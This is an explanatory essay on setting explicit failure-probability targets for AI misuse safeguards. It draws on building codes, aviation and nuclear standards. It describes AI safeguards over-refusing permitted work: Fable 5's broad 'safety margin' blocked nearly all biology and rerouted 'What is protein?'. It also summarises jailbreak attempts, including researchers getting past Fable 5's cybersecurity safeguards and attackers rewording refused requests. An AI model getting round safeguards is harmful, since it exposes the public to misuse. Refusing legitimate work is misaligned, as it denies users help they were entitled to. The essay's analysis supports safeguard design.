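# Setting explicit target failure probabilities for AI misuse safeguards

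## Failure probabilities in structures and safeguards in AI models

A target failure probability is the highest probability of failure, over a stated period, that a code or rule accepts for a class of structures or systems. Structural engineers use these targets because loads and strengths both vary, and no affordable building can resist every possible load. For a beam in an ordinary European office block, the target is about 1.3 in a million per year. Companies that develop AI models have a partly similar problem. Their safeguards against misuse let some harmful requests through and also block some people who meant no harm. Under one proposal, a developer would write down in advance how often each of these errors may happen, much as a building code does for collapse, and then design and audit the safeguards against the two figures.

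### Load and resistance

Let S be the largest bending effect that furniture, people, snow and wind produce in a beam over a year, and let R be the largest bending effect the beam can resist. The beam fails if R is less than S. S varies from year to year, and R varies from beam to beam because steel and concrete differ between batches and builders never match the drawn dimensions exactly.

Engineers draw this as two humps on one axis, as in the Australian Building Codes Board's *Structural Reliability Verification Method* (2019), with load on the left and resistance on the right. Failures come from the region where the tails overlap, where an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak beam. To get the failure probability P, take each possible load s, multiply its probability density by the probability that the resistance lies below s, and add up the results over all loads:

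P = ∫ F_R(s) · f_S(s) ds

Here f_S is the density of the load and F_R(s) is the probability that R is less than s. (The overlapping area on the drawing is not itself P, though the two usually grow and shrink together.)

If R and S are independent and normally distributed, the integral has a simple solution because the margin R − S is also normal. Its mean is the mean of R minus the mean of S, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their variances. Dividing the margin's mean by its standard deviation gives the reliability index β, the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, where failure begins. The failure probability is then P = Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

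Suppose the yearly maximum load effect has a mean of 200 kilonewton-metres and a standard deviation of 30, and the resistance has a mean of 435 and a standard deviation of 40. The margin between them then has a mean of 235 and a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50. The reliability index β is therefore 235/50 = 4.7, and the yearly probability of failure P is Φ(−4.7), or about 1.3 in a million.

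Small design changes have a large effect on P. Lowering the mean resistance by 8 percent, from 435 to 400, reduces β to 4.0 and raises P about 24-fold, to about 32 in a million. Doubling the scatter of the load while keeping the original means reduces β to about 3.3 and raises P to roughly 560 in a million. The average strength is still 2.2 times the average load in this second case, so the ratio of strength to load does not by itself determine how safe the beam is. Vrouwenvelder (2014) gives a quick approximation, P ≈ 10^−β for β between 1 and 4, which is accurate to within a factor of about three.

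Nobody has checked these calculated failure probabilities by observing a million beams for a year. They come from the far tails of assumed curves, so they depend on which curves are assumed. The Australian method uses lognormal curves for both load and resistance, and its handbook says that the resulting benchmark "may or may not have any relation to the real probability of failure". The European basis-of-design standard, *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), likewise describes these probabilities as notional, useful for setting safety factors and comparing structures. They are notional in large part because of human error. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety's model code, sets targets for structures as designed rather than as built, and excludes failures from error or ignorance.

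### From one year to fifty

A failure probability means little without a period. A structure survives 50 years only by surviving each year in turn, so if the years are independent,

1 − P₅₀ = (1 − P₁)⁵⁰, or equally Φ(β₅₀) = [Φ(β₁)]⁵⁰.

If the one-year failure probability P₁ is 1.3 in a million, the 50-year probability P₅₀ is about 65 in a million, which corresponds to a β of 3.83. EN 1990 lists β values of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years. These express roughly the same requirement, although the second may look laxer. The rounded β of 3.8 corresponds to a 50-year failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

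The assumption that failures in different years are independent is only partly true. Each year brings new storms and traffic, but the beam stays the same, so a weak beam is weak from the start. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) analyses a 50-metre concrete bridge with no deterioration and no growth in traffic. The probability of failure was highest in the first years, because a bridge that has stood for decades is less likely to be a weak one. A bridge that just meets a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years therefore falls short of 4.7 in its first year.

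### Two kinds of failure

A structure can fail its users without endangering anyone, as when a floor sags until the doors jam or a footbridge sways until people avoid it. EN 1990 distinguishes such failures from collapse using limit states, which are boundaries beyond which a structure no longer meets a requirement. Ultimate limit states concern collapse and similar structural failures, while serviceability limit states concern whether the structure remains useful. For example, the recommended limit of 0.7 metres per second squared on a footbridge's vertical acceleration is set for comfort, not to prevent collapse.

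Each kind has its own target. The values below are from the 2002 edition and apply to structural members of ordinary buildings such as homes and offices. CEN has since published a successor, *EN 1990:2023* (2023). "Irreversible" means that some of the damage, such as a permanent sag, remains after the load is removed.

| Limit state in EN 1990 | β, 1 year | P, 1 year | β, 50 years | P, 50 years |
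|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| Serviceability (irreversible) | 2.9 | 1.9 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 7 in 100 |

The standard's target annual probability for a loss of usefulness is about 1,400 times its target for a collapse. Committees base such values on cost, consequences and past practice. The practice of setting separate targets for two failures of very different severity carries over to AI.

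### The layers of a misuse safeguard

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, defines misuse safeguards in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of an AI system. The term can also cover measures aimed at the user, such as identity checks and account bans. Developers combine several safeguards because none is reliable alone.

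The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of this layer with the other production safeguards turned off, against simulated attackers who adapt and escalate over a conversation.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen the traffic to and from a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them. An output classifier filters the answer as the model produces it, and an input classifier catches requests written to get around the output classifier. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, so that they could change the rules and retrain. The output classifier read only the answer, which can look innocent without its question. Perez and Sharma (2026), in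 *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore introduced a classifier that reads the answer in the context of the whole conversation. To save compute, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. Their system refused 0.05 percent of real users' traffic. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it is composing an answer.

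Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's system sends it to a less capable model, so a blocked request can still get a response.

Identity checks let a developer vary access by user. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biology abilities of GPT-5.6 for vetted defenders. Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Other measures respond to what users have already done. OpenAI runs automated checks for unsafe patterns across many conversations, which can identify a user whose individual requests all look harmless, and then removes that user with an account ban. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, lists such "actor-level enforcement" among the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

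Patching is the last layer. When someone reports a way around the safeguards, OpenAI's staff reproduce it, fix it and test again. Anthropic did the same in June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding and debugging work more often.

Stacking layers can cut failures steeply. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and miss them independently, then one in 1,000 gets past all three. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because a disguise that fools the input classifier may well fool the model too, so that stopping the request depends mostly on the third layer. Structural engineers also have to check how component failures combine. JCSS's *Reliability* distinguishes the reliability of a component from that of the system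 because only some structures have other paths to carry the load when one member fails.

### Missed harms, false refusals and the cut-off

Safeguards can err in two ways. A missed harm, or false negative, is a harmful request that the safeguards let through with a useful answer. A false refusal, or false positive, is a legitimate request that the safeguards block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the system moved the question to a weaker model. Anthropic has since fixed that case.

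Missed harms vary greatly in importance. A jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, may elicit only one narrow behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a domain. Perez and Sharma tested for one using eight target questions. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got the model to answer all eight in as much detail as an undefended model would.

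Deciding what counts as a missed harm is harder than deciding whether a beam has broken. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government put the model under export controls. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do everything in the report and that the work was routine defence. Because the two sides judged the same outputs differently, harm needs a written definition before anyone samples outputs to count the harms that were missed.

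The two errors are linked because a classifier typically produces a score, and the developer picks the cut-off above which the system blocks a request. Suppose legitimate requests score 30 on average and harmful ones 70, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. With the cut-off at 50, the classifier blocks 2.3 percent of legitimate requests and misses 2.3 percent of harmful ones. Lowering the cut-off to 40 reduces missed harms to 0.13 percent but raises false refusals to 16 percent. At 60, the two figures swap. As with load and resistance, the errors occur because the tails of the two distributions overlap, so moving the cut-off reduces one error rate only by raising the other.

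Only a classifier that separates the two groups better can reduce one error without increasing the other. If retraining raises the average harmful score from 70 to 80 and the cut-off stays at 50, false refusals remain at 2.3 percent and missed harms drop to 0.13 percent.

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to fire on requests that it knew were probably benign. It called this extra zone a "safety margin" and made it much larger than in earlier launches. At launch, the model's safeguards blocked almost all biology. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to add detailed exemptions for benign uses and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. These changes moved the boundary and also made the classifier better at distinguishing benign requests from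 harmful ones. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's cybersecurity abilities would stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Structural engineers mostly avoid this tradeoff. Adding steel to a floor tends to make it both stronger and stiffer, so the two limit states improve together and the owner pays for the extra steel. With a fixed classifier, a developer who wants fewer missed harms must accept more false refusals, and the people refused are often the doctors and security engineers whom the model could have helped most.

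### The proposal, and the main difference

Anthropic's accounts of Fable 5 describe the safety margin in words and diagrams but give no accepted rate for either error. The proposal is to set the highest acceptable rate of missed harms in a named domain and the highest acceptable rate of false refusals among legitimate users. The first corresponds to the ultimate limit state and the second to serviceability. A developer would design the layers to meet both rates, test against them before release, and have someone else check the result. The AI Security Institute has argued for part of this, asking what thresholds developers could set on measured safeguard performance for a given level of risk.

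The comparison has one large flaw, which is that attackers adapt to safeguards. Past weather is a fair guide to the load on a building because storms do not change in response to the building. An attacker can read each refusal, reword the request and try again. In the example above, a harmful request that first scored 70 may score 45 after an afternoon of rewriting, so the 2.3 percent measured on ordinary harmful requests does not apply to determined attackers. Attackers also share what works. Once a universal jailbreak circulates, missed harms arrive in clusters rather than independently, and the formula that converts an annual probability into a fifty-year one no longer applies. The AI Security Institute expects both new evasion methods and more people attempting them after a model's release, and Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A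 rate of missed harms is therefore meaningful only alongside a description of the attacker, including their skill, money, time and access.

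## How building codes choose and justify the number

A committee chose the annual target failure probability of 1.3 in a million for a beam in a European office, and other committees have chosen targets ten or more times higher for the same kind of building. A committee can set its target by computing how reliable existing buildings are and keeping to that level, by finding the level at which construction and failure together cost least, or by working out how much a society should spend to save a life. Most codes mix these methods, and a reader usually cannot tell from the published number which one the committee relied on.

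### Calibration to accepted practice

Before 1970, structural codes used safety factors. They had no formal reliability targets, according to *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023). An engineer might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60 percent of the stress at which steel yields, a safety factor of 5/3, but nobody knew the corresponding probability of failure. In NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the engineer Bruce Ellingwood calls that factor "a value judgment" by the people who wrote the standard.

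Calibration turns the old judgement into a number. In the summer of 1979 Ellingwood brought three other specialists, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell, to the US National Bureau of Standards. Their report, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), became a model for codes in several countries. They first collected data on how loads and strengths vary. Compact steel beams, for example, were on average 7 percent stronger than their nominal strength, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 13 percent. They then computed the reliability index β, over 50 years, of members that only just satisfied the codes in force in 1979.

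| Member and load, 1979 US codes | β, 50 years | P, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 | less than 1 in a trillion |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million |
| Concrete beam, floor load | 2.8 | 1 in 390 |
| Steel beam, floor load | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |
| Steel beam, earthquake, Los Angeles | 1.5 | 1 in 15 |

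A brick wall was billions of times less likely to fail than the steel beam resting on it, though nobody had chosen that difference. Each material had its own committee with its own habits, and the masonry rules assumed so little strength that inspected test walls were more than five times as strong as their nominal value.

The four authors chose values typical of the most common designs rather than averaging all this, reasoning that engineers generally agreed those designs were satisfactory. They set β at 3.0 for floor and snow loads, 2.5 for combinations with wind and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. Over 50 years these correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. The authors used the β values to derive safety factors for loads, but left the committees for steel, concrete and timber free to aim for other values.

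The authors suspected that their calculation exaggerated the danger when it gave a 1-in-25 chance of failure, because it treats each member alone. In a real building, the cladding takes some of the load and weak members can pass load to stronger neighbours. They kept the low safety target because buildings "do not seem to experience problems", and they invited the profession either to justify it or to raise it. This reasoning seems the weakest part of the calibration, because strong earthquakes are rare in any one city and a few quiet decades are poor evidence. The Bureau's own staff had also found deficiencies in the codes' safety provisions when they investigated damage from the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and other disasters of the period.

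Calibration does have the technical advantage that many errors in the assumed load and strength curves cancel if engineers use the same curves to assess the old designs and derive the new rules. Köhler (2020) makes this point in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, but adds that a committee that only compares new designs with old ones cannot say how safe either is.

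The errors cancel only within one set of assumptions, so a β from one country means little in another. Vrouwenvelder lists values that researchers and code committees published around that time. Galambos's value for the United States was 3.0 for 50 years, which is a yearly failure probability of about 27 in a million. Two German researchers gave 4.7 for one year (about 1.3 in a million) and 3.8 for 50 years, and a Nordic committee gave 4.2 for one year (about 13 in a million). The American probability is about 20 times the German one, but most of that gap probably comes from different assumptions about loads and strengths, not from a difference in how often buildings collapsed.

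EN 1990 has the same values, 4.7 and 3.8, that the German researchers published in 1981. Köhler could find no document showing how the 4.7 was derived or justified. He also points out that two annexes of the standard treat it differently, one as a minimum for every structure and the other as a target for the average. According to the standard, its safety factors are based mainly on long building experience, so the European number supplements calibration to past practice.

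### Minimising total cost

Economic optimisation balances the extra cost of building a stronger structure against the lower average cost of failures. Let p measure the strength the designer chooses, at a cost of C_I per unit. The rest of the building costs C₀, and a failure costs C₀ to rebuild plus H for other losses, such as damaged property, lost business and compensation for deaths and injuries. P(p) is the yearly probability of failure.

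Future failures count for less than present spending for two reasons. Money earns interest at a rate γ, and each year there is a chance ω that the owner replaces the building for some unrelated reason, after which its strength no longer matters. A cost of one dollar a year for as long as the building stands is therefore worth 1/(γ + ω) dollars today. The expected total cost is

C(p) = C₀ + C_I·p + P(p)·(C₀ + H)/(γ + ω).

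At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero, so

−dP/dp = C_I·(γ + ω)/(C₀ + H).

Köhler derives the same condition from a fuller model in which society keeps rebuilding under the same rule. The condition is met when the last unit of added strength costs as much as the failures it prevents.

To get an actual target one needs the shape of P(p). Vrouwenvelder uses P = exp(−p/a), where a is larger when loads and strengths scatter more. The slope is then −P/a, and the optimal failure probability is

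P* = a·C_I·(γ + ω)/(C₀ + H).

Suppose an office building costs $10 million and a collapse would do a further $20 million of harm. Interest is 3 percent a year and the building has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming obsolete, so γ + ω is 0.05. Cutting the failure probability tenfold takes $20,000 of extra steel. Under the exponential formula, a tenfold cut requires a·ln 10 units of strength, so a·C_I is $20,000/2.303, or about $8,700. P* is then 8,700 × 0.05/30,000,000, or 14.5 in a million per year, which corresponds to a β of about 4.2. The table shows how the costs change above and below P*, with construction cost measured relative to the weakest design.

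| Yearly failure probability | Extra construction cost | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 | $46,000 |
| 1 in a million | $60,000 | $600 | $60,600 |
| 1 in 10 million | $80,000 | $60 | $80,060 |

Making a building ten times safer than the optimum wastes about $12,000, while making it ten times riskier wastes about $58,000, so a committee that is unsure of its inputs has an economic reason to err towards safety.

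The formula also shows that the consequences of failure alone cannot determine the target. If the same building already stands, and strengthening it costs $200,000 for each tenfold cut in the failure probability, P* rises to 145 in a million and β drops to 3.6. A collapse would be just as bad, but each tenfold cut now costs ten times as much, and the money would do more good elsewhere. If the building is new and a collapse would cost $90 million in total, P* falls to about 5 in a million and β rises to 4.4. Interest matters less, since a 5 percent rate would only move β from 4.2 to 4.1. Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, found the same ordering in a more detailed model, where the optimum depended mainly on the costs of construction, failure and extra safety.

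The best-known table of targets comes from this kind of calculation. The table, in the JCSS model code cited in the previous section, gives a one-year β for each combination of consequences and cost of safety. ISO 2394:2015, the international standard on structural reliability, has the same values.

| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
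|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (5 in 10,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (5 in a million) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

The probabilities are JCSS's rounded values. The consequence classes depend on a ratio ρ, the combined cost of construction and failure divided by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor when ρ is below about 2 (silos and farm buildings), moderate from 2 to 5 (offices and apartment blocks), and large from 5 to 10 (hospitals, theatres and main bridges). The office in the example has a ρ of 3, and its computed optimum of 4.2 matches the middle cell, though different assumed costs would have given a different optimum.

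JCSS's advice on using the table follows the formula closely. When the coefficient of variation of the load or strength exceeds 40 percent, as in many earthquake designs, a is large, so each tenfold cut in failure probability needs much more material. JCSS advises a lower reliability target in these cases because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. The American calibrators had observed that codes accept more risk from earthquakes than from the weight of furniture, and JCSS's reasoning gives an economic argument for doing so. Structures with a life of less than about ten years may also have a lower β. Members that break without warning need a higher one, since people have no time to get out.

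The table only covers ρ up to 10. Above that, if the absolute loss is also large, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

Optimisation also relies on judgement, although it looks more objective than calibration, because it needs a value for H, the cost of failure, which includes deaths and things with no market price. For historic buildings, Holický falls back on expert judgement because the artistic value that a collapse would destroy is so hard to express in money. Köhler suggests getting around the problem by assuming that existing codes are optimal on average and solving for the H that would make them so. The assumption has some basis, since society keeps building under these codes and seems to tolerate the deaths that occur. But the estimate then depends on the judgement behind the old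 codes, and any error in them becomes an error in the estimated cost of failure.

A second limitation is that the target may not count every cause of failure. The optimum condition contains only the slope of P, so failures that extra steel would not prevent do not affect it. Gross human error may cause many collapses. Leaving it out of the model hardly changes the best design, but the value of P at that design then excludes those collapses. Köhler concludes that engineers should apply a target only to cases modelled in much the same way as the ones from which it was derived.

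The classes are also coarse. In his lecture *Target Reliability II*, Köhler says that nine cells suit the amount of information available but that engineers struggle to place a structure in one of them. The table does not define a "normal" cost of safety in monetary terms. In the 2020 draft, he writes that committees calibrating design rules generally classify everything as regular, moderate and medium, and so arrive at 4.2 without doing the optimisation for the structures in question.

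### A floor for life safety

When a building is cheap, has many occupants and would cost its owner little if it failed, the economically optimal design may leave the occupants with too high a risk of death. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, warn that the JCSS targets therefore do not guarantee an acceptable level of life safety. Their remedy, which ISO 2394 adopted in 2015, is a minimum reliability that applies even when the economic optimum is lower.

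They derive the minimum from the marginal lifesaving cost principle. Society should pay for any safety measure that saves one more life for less than a stated sum, the societal willingness to pay (SWTP), whatever the owner stands to gain. If a collapse would kill N people on average, the principle requires more strength until

−dP/dp ≤ C_I·(γ + ω)/(SWTP·N).

This condition replaces the whole cost of failure in the economic condition with the value of the lives, and it uses an interest rate chosen by society rather than the owner. The economic optimum is therefore already safe enough when SWTP·N is smaller than C₀ + H, and the life-safety floor governs when it is larger.

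In the office example, suppose the SWTP is $3 million. If a collapse would kill five people, their lives count for $15 million, less than the $30 million cost of failure, and the floor is 29 in a million (β of 4.0). The optimum of 14.5 in a million is already safer than that, so it stands. If a collapse would kill 20 people, their lives count for $60 million and the floor tightens to about 7 in a million (β of 4.3), so the designer must make the building safer than the economic optimum. Consistent accounting would already have included those deaths in H. The floor protects against cases where H omits them or values them only at the compensation the owner would have to pay.

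The willingness to pay usually comes from the Life Quality Index, which Jatin Nathwani, Mahesh Pandey and Niels Lind proposed in the 1990s. In its simplest form the index is

L = g^q · e,

where g is yearly income per person, e is life expectancy at birth and q reflects how people trade working time against leisure. Spending on safety lowers g and raises e. The spending is worthwhile as long as L does not fall, which limits it to (g/q)·(Δe/e) per person per year for a gain of Δe. With an income of $40,000, a life expectancy of 80 years and q of 0.2, a measure that adds one day to everyone's life expectancy would justify about $7 per person per year. Analysts then convert such amounts into a sum per life saved.

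The sums differ widely between countries because incomes do. Köhler reproduces figures from ISO 2394 that are based on 2008 incomes and adjusted for purchasing power. At 3 percent interest, they are $4.3 million for Australia, $2.8 million for the United States, $712,000 for Brazil and $48,000 for Mali. He insists that they represent what a national economy can afford to spend on small reductions in risk, not the value of a person's life. That distinction is fair, but a designer who uses the figures will still build a less reliable school in Mali than in Australia if steel costs the same in both countries.

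ISO 2394 sets a minimum one-year β of 3.1 where saving a life through extra strength is expensive, 3.7 where the cost is moderate and 4.2 where it is cheap. *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) gives the ranges from the final draft. The three values match the "minor consequences" column of the JCSS table, but the rows mean different things. Extra strength costs less per life saved when a failure is expected to kill more people, so a crowded building can move into a stricter row even if its steel costs no less.

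A simpler approach limits the risk to each individual and needs no price. Vrouwenvelder writes the criterion as P·P(d|f) < k·10⁻⁵ per year, where P is the probability that the structure fails and P(d|f) is the chance that a given occupant dies if it does. The factor k depends on the cost of safety and on how voluntary the risk is. If a collapse kills a given occupant one time in ten and k is 1, the probability of failure must be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Vrouwenvelder's slides list the yearly risk of death from car travel as 1 in 13,000. The weakness of this approach is that k replaces the price, and committees choose k by looking at risks people already accept.

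### The values in EN 1990 and ASCE 7

EN 1990 sorts structures only by the consequences of failure. Its 2002 edition mentions the expense of reducing risk as a relevant factor but has no separate table row for it.

| EN 1990 reliability class | Examples | β, 1 year | P, 1 year | β, 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm buildings | 4.2 | 13 in a million | 3.3 |
| RC2 | Homes and offices | 4.7 | 1.3 in a million | 3.8 |
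| RC3 | Grandstands, public buildings | 5.2 | 0.1 in a million | 4.3 |

A barn in Europe has the same target that JCSS recommends for an office. Holický and colleagues note that the JCSS and ISO targets seem to be lower than the European ones, even where extra safety is cheap.

Köhler tested whether the European classes have the intended effect. Designers reach RC1 or RC3 by multiplying the unfavourable loads by 0.9 or 1.1. He computed the resulting one-year β for steel, concrete and timber members with different shares of permanent and variable load. The classes were closer together than their targets, and the computed values were systematically too low. Within a single class, β varied about as much as the difference between the RC1 and RC3 targets. Under his assumptions, the share of permanent load in a beam therefore affects its reliability about as much as whether the code treats it as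 part of a barn (RC1) or a grandstand (RC3).

The American standard ASCE 7-22, which descends from A58, also bases its targets on how a structure fails. People have time to leave when a steel beam sags for days but not when a brittle column fails, and some local failures spread until much of the building has collapsed. The standard's β values are for 50 years, and the figures in brackets are failures per million per year. Both exclude earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events.

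| Type of failure | Category I (storage, low occupancy) | Category II (most buildings) | Category III (schools, assembly halls) | Category IV (hospitals, emergency services) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sudden nor widespread | 2.5 (125) | 3.0 (30) | 3.25 (12.5) | 3.5 (5) |
| Sudden or widespread | 3.0 (30) | 3.5 (5) | 3.75 (2) | 4.0 (0.7) |
| Sudden and widespread | 3.5 (5) | 4.0 (0.7) | 4.25 (0.25) | 4.5 (0.1) |

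The American target β for an ordinary building with a ductile failure is 3.0, a figure that Structure magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?* also quotes. Ellingwood's group got this number by calibrating to the designs of 1979. Engineers have since refined the load maps and the statistics, but the accepted risk for this most common case has not changed. Per year, it is about 23 times the European figure. For failures that are both sudden and widespread, the American target is stricter than the European one.

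Seismic design has its own target, a 1 percent probability of collapse in 50 years, or about 200 in a million per year (Structure magazine, 2022). The other targets refer to the failure of any one member, which can happen without bringing down the building. The seismic target is 7 times as high as the ordinary member target, but this ratio therefore understates how much more risk the standard accepts from earthquakes. The underlying design rule, as the software firm ideCAD summarises it, allows an ordinary building a 10 percent chance of total or partial collapse in the strongest earthquake the code considers, and a hospital 2.5 percent.

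### Aviation and nuclear power

Aircraft certification has a well-known target of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration advises that any failure condition that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The limits are looser for less severe conditions: once in ten million flight hours for "hazardous" ones and once in 100,000 for "major" ones.

Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the accident record. They observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, which gave one in ten million per flight hour. They then assumed a round figure of about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and divided the allowance equally among them. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the limit allows each condition a probability of 3 in a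 million a year, which is in the same range as the building targets. One in a billion looks far stricter mostly because it covers a single hour and a single failure condition.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its 1986 safety goals by comparing the risk from a nuclear plant with existing risks. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to either its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying from cancer. The accident goal works out at about 5 in 10 million per person per year, based on American death rates in the 1980s. The Commission had to choose the 0.1 percent, but it did not need to put a price on life or use a record of acceptable reactors, which it could hardly have collected for events so rare.

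### Inputs for an AI safeguard

To calibrate a target for missed harms, a committee would need a set of past safeguards, their miss rates against the same attacker, and broad agreement that those safeguards were good enough. Perez and Sharma reported a refusal rate on real traffic and how many hours of attack their classifiers withstood, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for their models. But developers test against different attackers and count different things as harm, so the results do not form a series like the β values of 1979. Broad agreement is also lacking. Anthropic considered Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards adequate while the US government was restricting the model's export.

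Rapid change is a further obstacle. Ellingwood writes in his NIST retrospective that setting safety by judgement works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because people can learn from experience between one code and the next. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology classifier within months of launch, and the models that attackers can use to write jailbreaks improve just as quickly. The prospects are better for false refusals, since legitimate users generate evidence every day and complain when a system blocks them.

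Optimisation would require developers to know the cost of each further cut in missed harms. They can already measure much of this by retraining a classifier or moving its cut-off, rerunning the same tests, and recording the computing cost and the additional false refusals. In the previous section's example, the lower cut-off made false refusals about seven times as common. Developers would still have to put a price on a false refusal, which is uncomfortable but no harder than pricing a closed office.

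The expected loss from a missed harm is much harder to estimate. Most people who get a forbidden answer will do nothing with it, some will commit crimes they could have committed anyway, and a very few might kill thousands. The formula uses only the average loss, and when rare disasters make up most of that average, an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of 100. P* is inversely proportional to the loss, so the target would be wrong by the same factor. Structural engineers work with a ρ between 1 and 10 and analyze anything larger separately. The most dangerous biological misuse would also need separate analysis.

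The optimal failure probability also depends on the obsolescence rate, ω. A building has a 2 percent chance of replacement each year, whereas a developer may replace a model within a year. Raising ω from 0.02 to 1 in the office example increases the optimal yearly failure probability about 20-fold, because the extra safety has much less time to recover its cost. Applied naively, the formula would therefore justify weak safeguards on short-lived models. ω should instead reflect the life of the safeguard, since classifiers, training data and lists of known attacks carry over to the next release. Attackers also keep harmful information after the developer withdraws the model, so the loss H must include what they do with it later.

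For a life-safety floor, the willingness to pay and the social interest rate are available for many countries. The missing input is N, the expected number of deaths per missed harm, which depends on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. A nuclear-style goal would remove the need for a willingness to pay, but it would still require an estimate of uplift. For example, holding a model to 0.1 percent of the existing risk from deliberate poisoning requires knowing how many poisonings the model adds. A life-safety floor also requires choosing whose willingness to pay to use. The people in a building mostly live in the country whose code governs it, but a jailbroken model can harm people anywhere, and the published sums for Mali and Australia differ by a factor of about 90.

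## Specifying the load, and specifying the attacker

An engineer designing an ordinary beam uses the loads and factors given in a building code rather than computing the beam's failure probability. A committee has chosen those loads and factors so that a beam that passes the check comes close to the target probability. A developer with a target for missed harms would need an equivalent description of an attacker that its staff can design and test against. Committees derive design loads from long records of wind, snow and floor loads, but the record of attackers is much thinner, and attackers react to what the developer does.

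### From a target to a design check

The check starts from characteristic values, which are fixed points on the distributions of loads and strengths. *Calibration* (Köhler, 2020) gives the usual choices. The characteristic value of a strength is the value that 95 percent of specimens exceed. For a permanent load, such as a building's own weight, it is the median. For a load that varies over time, it is the value that the year's largest load has a 2 percent chance of exceeding. Engineers call this a 50-year load because its return period, the average time between larger loads, is 1/0.02 = 50 years. The name can mislead, since the chance of at least one larger load in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent.

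The code therefore adds a margin through partial safety factors. The designer multiplies the characteristic load e_k by one factor, divides the characteristic resistance r_k by another, and checks that

r_k/γ_R ≥ γ_E · e_k.

The target determines the size of the factors. If load and resistance are independent and normal, a beam reaches a required β when their means are β·√(σ_R² + σ_S²) apart. To split this distance between the two sides, define

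α_R = σ_R/√(σ_R² + σ_S²) and α_S = σ_S/√(σ_R² + σ_S²).

The requirement then becomes

μ_R − α_R·β·σ_R ≥ μ_S + α_S·β·σ_S,

with the design resistance on the left and the design load on the right.

The beam from the first section had a mean load effect of 200 kilonewton-metres (standard deviation 30), a mean resistance of 435 (standard deviation 40), and a β of 4.7. α_R is 0.8 and α_S is 0.6, and both sides of the inequality come to about 285. The characteristic load is 262 and the characteristic resistance is 369, so the load factor is 285/262 = 1.09 and the resistance factor is 369/285 = 1.30. A designer who applies these two factors gets a β of 4.7 without knowing any of the statistics.

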